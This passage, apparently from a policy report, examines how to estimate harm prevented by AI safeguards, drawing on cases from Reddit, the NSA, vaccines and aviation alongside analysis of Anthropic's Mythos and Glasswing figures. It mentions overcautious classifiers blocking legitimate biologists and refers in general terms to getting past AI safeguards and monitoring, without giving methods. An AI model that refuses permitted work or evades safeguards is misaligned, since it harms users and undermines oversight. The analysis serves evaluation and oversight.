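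Hong's control group had no AI, so a repeat of the study should also include people with an open-weight model. Researchers could give one group Mythos 5.2, a second group the more restricted Fable 5.2 plus the best open-weight model, and a third only the internet. The difference between the first two groups' results would approximate what the safeguards prevent, after allowing for people who switch to another model when blocked.

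Trials with novices are less suited to hacking, because a model may not need a skilled partner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It makes more sense to test what such a model can do alone and then check whether a freely available model can do the same.

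### When a safeguard reaches some people first

Sometimes a company introduces a safeguard for some people and not others, and researchers can compare the two groups without running an experiment. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one devoted to mocking fat people and a racist one. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared people who had posted in those two forums with similar people whose forums had stayed open.

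Unusually many of the affected users left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful, so displacement within Reddit was small. The researchers couldn't see what the users who left did on other sites.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later followed two other communities that had moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. In one of them, which supported Donald Trump, the remaining users also became more hostile by several measures, so the new site may have made its most committed members more extreme. A count of the people who moved would have missed these changes.

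Suppose an AI developer introduces a fraud classifier in one group of countries in January and in another in July. Between January and June, reported scams fall from 100 to 85 per million people in the first group and from 90 to 88 in the second. Scams fell by 2 per million without the classifier, so its estimated effect is a reduction of 15 minus 2, or 13 per million.

Scammers work across borders, which makes a staged introduction hard to evaluate. A classifier that covers accounts in Cambodia protects people in Canada, so the developer would have to compare victims by where the scammers were, which victims seldom know. Scammers in the places covered first could also pretend to be somewhere not yet covered, which would make the figures for both groups misleading. A staged introduction might work better for local crimes, such as students using AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates.

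Safeguards sometimes disappear by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's biology classifiers that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The lack of a known attack doesn't show that the classifiers are unnecessary, because the chats were with Anthropic's contractors, who are presumably much less likely to want a biological weapon than a random member of the public. If the company still has the chats, it could run the classifiers on them now and have experts read whatever they flag. That would give it many of the benefits of random release without letting anything new through.

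### Counting the misuse that companies catch

The first input in the basic estimate is the number of attempts, and the closest figure developers publish is the number of accounts they ban. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. Anthropic reported 690,000 for the following six months. By the first half of 2026, the total had reached 11.4 million.

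Misuse probably didn't fall by more than a third and then rise more than sixteenfold within a year. Part of the swing in bans may come from a change in what the company counts. In August 2025 it attributed its bans to violations of its usage policy and didn't mention the terms-of-service and regional violations that the latest total includes. The share of appeals that users won also rose, from about 4% in late 2024 to about 11% in early 2026. The bans may have become less accurate, or more of the people with good grounds for an appeal may have appealed.

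Bans can rise even as misuse falls. Suppose 1,000 scammers use a chatbot and the developer catches 20% of them, so it bans 200. The next year there are 800 scammers, but better monitoring catches half, so the developer bans 400. Bans have doubled while the number of scammers has fallen by a fifth. If those 400 bans then scare off most of the remaining scammers, the third year's count will be low, and someone who reads it as a measure of effort will think the developer has become careless.

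Figures on child abuse material depend on detection in the same way. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84% of them came from matching uploads against lists of known images, and another 13% came from a classifier that detects new ones. Without that classifier, the company would have sent about 2,000 fewer reports, but the children in those images would have been no safer.

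Other companies mostly report cases. OpenAI disrupted and described more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini models, mainly to work faster at things they could already do. These reports are useful evidence about methods, and Google's finding suggests that AI gave skilled hackers little new capability at that time. But a network might be two people who need help with translation or a compound with hundreds of workers, so we can learn very little about losses by counting networks.

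Developers might be able to estimate hidden misuse the way ecologists estimate fish populations. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 400 scam networks, and police investigations independently find 100 that used the same chatbot. If 40 networks are on both lists, the monitoring seems to catch about 40% of all such networks, which implies a total of about 1,000. The method fails if the two lists aren't independent. Clumsy networks are probably easier for both the developer and the police to find, in which case the true total is higher than 1,000.

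### Learning from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

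The American government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. Analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't want to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. The system has received more than two million reports.

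These reports are much better for finding dangers than for counting them. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to. A rise in reports about one airport may therefore mean only that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting. NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

An AI near miss might be a harmful request that the model answered in full before monitoring caught it, or a banned user who came back and went unnoticed for months. OpenAI discovered one such user only after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. If every developer had to report such cases to an independent body, a company could learn about a new bypass before anyone used it against its own model. The reports would have to stay confidential for a while, because readers could follow them to repeat any bypass that still works.

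Near misses can help us estimate prevented harm if we know how often they lead to actual harm. Suppose investigators follow up 200 scam operations that developers interrupted late and find that 60 already had victims. They could then guess that about 30% of similar operations would have found victims if developers had caught them a little later. Aviation investigators can make such estimates because they have crashes to study as well as close calls. There are no AI-assisted biological attacks to compare with near misses, so nobody knows whether one near miss in ten would have led to disaster or one in ten million.

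### Modelling a world without the safeguard

Researchers who can't run an experiment can model what would have happened without the intervention. Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives in the 50 years since the World Health Organization began its global immunisation programme. They modelled deaths from 14 diseases with and without the vaccination that took place, then calculated the difference. About 146 million of the people saved were children under five.

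Measles vaccination accounts for about 94 million of the lives saved, so the total depends heavily on how many children measles would otherwise have killed. Better food and medical care would have saved some of those children anyway, and researchers have to assume how many. If the measles figure is 30% too high, the total falls to about 132 million, which would still be an enormous benefit. The researchers had good evidence to start from, including vaccine trials and records from before countries used the vaccines.

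Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented are much further apart. Watson and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if the calculation is based on all excess deaths during the pandemic rather than only those officially attributed to the virus. In 2025, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. The 19.8 million estimate is about eight times as large, even though it covers a shorter period.

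Both teams knew roughly how many people had died, but they disagreed about how many more would have died without vaccines. Watson's team simulated how the virus would have spread without them, assuming that people and governments would otherwise have behaved as they did. Under that assumption, infections surge through populations that have mostly reopened. This probably makes the estimate too high, because many people would have stayed at home if hospitals had filled up again, and governments might have ordered them to.

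Ioannidis's team multiplied the number of vaccinated people who were likely to catch the virus by the risk of death and by the vaccine's protection, rather than simulating those extra waves. They assumed a lower risk of death than Watson's team did, and put the protection against death at 75% before the Omicron variant and 50% afterwards. They also concentrated on people the vaccine protected directly. In Watson's larger estimate, about a fifth of the lives saved came from indirect effects such as slower spread and less crowded hospitals. Without those effects, Watson's estimate would fall from 19.8 million to about 15.5 million, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the other assumptions.

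This disagreement isn't visible in the published ranges. Watson's team gave a narrow range of 19.1 to 20.4 million for the larger estimate, which would not lead a reader to expect another team's estimate of 2.5 million. The range reflects the uncertainty within their model but doesn't include the possibility that people would have behaved differently.

A model of AI-assisted fraud would need a similar assumption about what banned scammers do next. If one developer assumed that half of them switch to an equally good tool and another assumed that 95% do, the first would report ten times as much prevented harm from the same bans. Estimates would be more useful if developers published results for several switching rates, so that readers could choose the one they believed.

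Police reports could at least show whether the model's prediction of the remaining fraud was roughly right. A model of prevented biological attacks would have no comparable data to check against, so its estimate would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions about how many people want to carry out such an attack and how much AI would help them.

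## Who is believed about prevented harm, and whether the evidence changes minds

When an estimate of prevented harm depends mostly on assumptions, readers who can't check those assumptions have to decide whether to trust the people who made them. US officials asked the public for that kind of trust in 2013, but their best-known figure was discredited within months.

### The 54 plots

That June, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including numbers and times but not what people said. President Obama responded that surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. In July Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said the NSA's programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times.

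That total covered both the phone records and other surveillance, including a programme that intercepted foreigners' communications overseas. In October, a senator asked the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, how many cases had depended on the phone records. Alexander agreed that it was one, or possibly two.

*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) describes the one clear case. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Nobody in the case was planning an attack. Officials had argued that the database saved precious time, but the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip to begin monitoring Moalin's calls.

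The same review, for the think tank New America, covered 225 people who had faced American terrorism charges since September 11, 2001, or had died before they could be charged. Phone records seemed to have helped start the investigation of only four of them (1.8%), Moalin and his three co-defendants. Surveillance of foreigners overseas probably played a role for another ten. Informants, tips from families and other traditional methods started 60% of the cases.

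Wittes (2014) called the review "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*. He argued that the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, and its ideal operation might break up a plot overseas without anyone appearing in an American court. Phone records could also help later in an investigation, for example by showing whether a bomber had contacts abroad. Wittes added that the 225 people were involved in only 105 separate incidents, but counting incidents would make the phone records look even less useful, since Moalin's case was only one of the 105.

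Bergen and colleagues also couldn't tell what had started the investigations of 62 people. If phone records had secretly started a tenth of those, the share started by phone records would rise from 1.8% to about 4.5%.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, could go further because it saw secret evidence. Its chairman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the NSA had demonstrated the programme to the board and that intelligence agencies had given it classified briefings and documents (*The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2015). The board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a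 dozen specific recommendations*. Reason's *NSA Telephone Spying Is Illegal and Useless* reports that the board also concluded the programme had added "only minimal value" to what the government already achieved by other means, a comparison left out by the officials who cited 54 plots.

The board voted 3–2 to recommend ending the programme. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that thwarted plots weren't the only measure of its value. She said the records might help with the next large threat, or show that a foreign plot had no American branch, so that the government didn't have to ground every airliner. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the programme as insurance, but no number of uneventful years could refute it.

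Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) reports the board's finding that the replacement had led to only one significant investigation by 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that cited its data, only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

The 54-plot claim came from people who ran or defended the surveillance, and the public couldn't examine most of the cases, but neither fact made the claim false. Geoffrey Stone, who served on a separate White House review panel, called the difference between the overseas programme and the phone records "night and day". Officials had used a single total to defend both, so anyone who learned how little the phone records had contributed had reason to doubt the more useful overseas programme too.

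The government did have a case for secrecy. In December 2013, Judge William Pauley upheld the phone-records programme and accepted that giving examples was "a dangerous stratagem" because it could reveal the agency's methods. Eleven days earlier, Judge Richard Leon had ruled against the programme, citing an "utter lack of evidence" that its speed had ever prevented an attack. AI developers can expect both reactions when they say they have stopped misuse but give no details.

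### Checking what Anthropic said about Mythos

An AI developer benefits from looking powerful, because customers want capable models, and from looking responsible, because customers and regulators worry about dangerous ones. It can appear both powerful and responsible by announcing that a model is too good at hacking for general release. The announcement may be true, but its audience has good reason to want outside evidence.

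Developers' accounts of particular successes are hard to check. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped an unnamed bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Readers can't tell whether the bank's usual checks, or an older model, would have caught it anyway. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the company's refusal to release details about its wider results "a big problem". (Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic and selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair software flaws.)

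The research group Epoch AI tried to check the claim about hacking ability against public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measured the ability to exploit a known flaw. The sceptics who thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

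It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations might have found more flaws simply because they were searching harder. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

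Epoch AI's review suggests that competitors took about seven months to catch up. If so, any harm the restriction prevented must fall mostly within those months. The review wasn't wholly independent, because many of its scores came from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

The security firm VulnCheck examined what happened to the flaws after Anthropic's models found them. It used Anthropic's public ledger of flaws the company has reported to software maintainers or plans to report. The table combines figures from the ledger and Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, both from November 2.

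| What Anthropic counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws its models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 were valid |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Ledger: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Ledger: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Ledger: reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Ledger: marked fixed | 217 |
| Dashboard: patched by maintainers | 629 |

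VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 as a damning result. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, objects that Anthropic's 629 is the fuller count, since it includes every reported flaw that maintainers have patched. Neither number includes patches that companies such as Microsoft make to their own software. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so VulnCheck has a commercial interest as well. Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

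The 4,866 figure is 92% of the 5,276 ledger entries that weren't duplicates or withdrawn, and 13% of all 37,966 possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) mistakenly gives it as almost 13% of the 5,276.

Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, a sixth of the total, and includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company doesn't have enough people to check the rest. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine.

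Maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An estimate of prevented harm based on Claude's ratings could therefore be much too high.

VulnCheck's argument about attacks is weaker. It traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It cites this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were very dangerous. But this may be the preparedness paradox again, since attackers had little chance to exploit flaws that maintainers repaired first. To find out, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that were not repaired.

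### Ways to make a claim checkable

Several arrangements could give outsiders better evidence than a developer's word.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What it misses | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A model's abilities, and how easily experts get past its safeguards | How ordinary criminals behave | Working bypasses and dangerous answers |
| External audits | Whether a company follows its own rules and counts consistently | Whether the rules prevent harm | Customers' data and security details |
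| Mandatory incident reports | Failures a company might prefer to hide | Successes, and failures nobody noticed | Victims' names and unrepaired gaps |
| Methods fixed in advance | Whether a company changed its measure after seeing the results | Whether the measure was any good | Detection methods still in use |
| Confidential access for reviewers | What blocked users and banned accounts were asking for | What those people did elsewhere | Almost all of the raw material |
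| False positives published beside blocks | How much friction accompanies the protection | How much harm the blocks prevented | Exact thresholds and test questions |

Government testers can run tests whose details nobody should publish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that required many steps. But Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, points out that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Governments also have their own interests. When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

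Auditors can be too lenient when the companies they check choose and pay them. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy among auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The White House accord and Illinois's new law both rely on outside auditors, so how those auditors are chosen and paid could matter a lot. Unlike a chimney's emissions, however, attacks that never happened cannot be measured and rechecked.

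Several state laws now require incident reports. These would correct one bias in what developers publish, because companies have little reason to publicise their failures. But the public already hears more about failures than successes, and the reports would add to that imbalance.

Fixing the method in advance would help with figures such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts, whose definition seems to have changed between reports. The flaw ledger shows how a company can commit itself without revealing secrets. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Changing one letter of the description would change the hash completely, and nobody can practically work out the description from the hash. Once the description is safe to publish, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the text.

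A matching hash doesn't show that a flaw was serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the dashboard shows only the hash and date of a finding withdrawn before publication, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong with it. The company did at least make an unflattering correction in November, when it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

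A developer could use hashes for claims about prevented harm too. Before banning a group of scam networks, it could write down how many victims it expected the networks to find, and how and when it would check whether they came back. It could publish a hash of the document at once and the document itself six months later, with the networks identified only by code numbers. It couldn't then switch to a more flattering measure if most of the networks returned.

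Confidential access is probably the most useful of these arrangements, because reviewers could read the cases themselves. Suppose they reviewed a random 1,000 of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 and found serious attempts at fraud in 20. That would imply between about 150,000 and 350,000 such accounts among all those banned, which is much more informative than the total number of bans. The reviewers could publish the estimate without revealing anyone's conversations.

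The oversight board's work on phone records suggests that this kind of access can also narrow a disagreement. The majority and the dissenters had access to the same secret evidence, and at the Senate hearing Brand didn't dispute the majority's account of past cases. She disagreed about what else should count as a benefit.

Publishing a classifier's false positives might make its developer more credible but reduce support for the classifier. In 2021 Petersen and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. A developer that discloses how many legitimate biologists its classifier blocks might likewise lose some support now but be more credible the next time it warns of a danger.

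### When information about prevention works

Credible evidence still might not change anyone's mind. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans to test whether information affects support for disaster preparedness. One question asked respondents to imagine voting on a dam for a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million, and its cost was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Even at the highest cost, the dam would pay for itself after one flood.

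The researchers randomised information about the cost and effectiveness of prevention, and both kinds shifted support in the expected direction. The effects were similar for supporters of different parties. This agrees with Hartmann's findings on flood preparations in Malawi.

Personal experience made less difference. Respondents who had been through a disaster weren't noticeably keener on preparedness, whether researchers measured experience by self-reports or local disaster records. People who expected a disaster weren't keener either, although patient people were. These are comparisons between people, so they could miss a brief surge of support after a disaster, like the one for flood protection in New Orleans. They still give some reason to doubt that an AI-assisted attack would by itself create lasting support for safeguards.

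The respondents didn't have to decide whether the dam's benefits were real, because the survey presented them as fact. A reader of an AI developer's report would first have to judge whether the developer was being honest.

Other evidence suggests that some kinds of information can make people more willing to take risks. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015), 89 students in England each made 200 choices between buttons in a safe area and buttons in a risky one. A safe button usually lost 2 pence, while a risky button usually lost 1 penny but had a 0.5% chance of losing 200 pence. The average losses were almost the same, and all the students could see the odds throughout.

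After every other choice, one group also saw a summary of what all 130 buttons in each area had just produced. These students chose the risky area 34% more often than students who saw no summaries. The increase was similar (39%) for a group that saw the result of just one random button in each area. When the risky area instead had small, frequent losses, the extra information made little difference.

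A summary could include the rare disaster and still make the risk look attractive. With 130 buttons, each with a 0.5% chance of a large loss, about half of the summaries would show no large loss, and most of the others would show one alongside 129 good results. The researchers cite a similar pattern from California, where people with earthquake insurance lowered their estimates of the risk as information about where and how often earthquakes occur became public.

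The students weren't necessarily making a mistake, since the two areas were almost equally good on average. But the result suggests that if a company reports every month that one request in 100,000 was dangerous, readers may mostly notice the other 99,999. Bechtel and Mannino's respondents learned how much damage a measure would prevent and what it would cost, and describing a rare danger that way may be more persuasive. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the wording caused the different results.

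Vaccine messages have often failed to change what people intend to do. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2014) tested four messages in a trial with 1,759 American parents. Some parents read a correction of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Others read about the diseases, saw photographs of sick children, or read a mother's account of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of the messages made parents more willing overall to vaccinate a future child.

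Some messages seemed to backfire. The correction reduced false beliefs about autism, but made the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. The photographs increased belief in a link between vaccines and autism, and the story about the baby increased belief in serious side effects.

Later studies cast more doubt on the backfire than on the failure to persuade. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler found a similar backfire when they corrected the belief that the flu vaccine can cause flu, but Haglin repeated that experiment in 2017 and didn't find it. Wood and Porter tested corrections of political claims on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found that backfires were extremely rare. Horne and colleagues improved people's attitudes to vaccines in 2015 with a mother's story, photographs and warnings about disease, materials much like those in the 2014 trial.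 But they measured general attitudes, which may be easier to change than parents' intentions to vaccinate a child.

The vaccine research most relevant to AI safeguards may be on how vaccination benefits other people. In experiments that Betsch and colleagues published in 2017, people in Asia, Europe and the United States became more willing to be vaccinated after learning how vaccination protects others. This suggests that a biologist blocked by a classifier might care about the strangers it protects, though she gains far less from it herself than a vaccinated person does from a vaccine.

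It is uncertain how well any of this applies to AI. The experiments on chatbot refusals by Wester and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues didn't test the effect of evidence about the harm refusals prevent. A developer could test this among users whose requests its classifier has just blocked. One group would see the usual notice, a second would also see the company's estimate of the harm the classifier prevents, and a third would see the same estimate from independent reviewers. With about 1,600 people in each group, the test would have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%.

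The developer should ask again after several weeks of ordinary use, in case any new support fades as quickly as Israeli car owners' habit of detaching their radio panels did.
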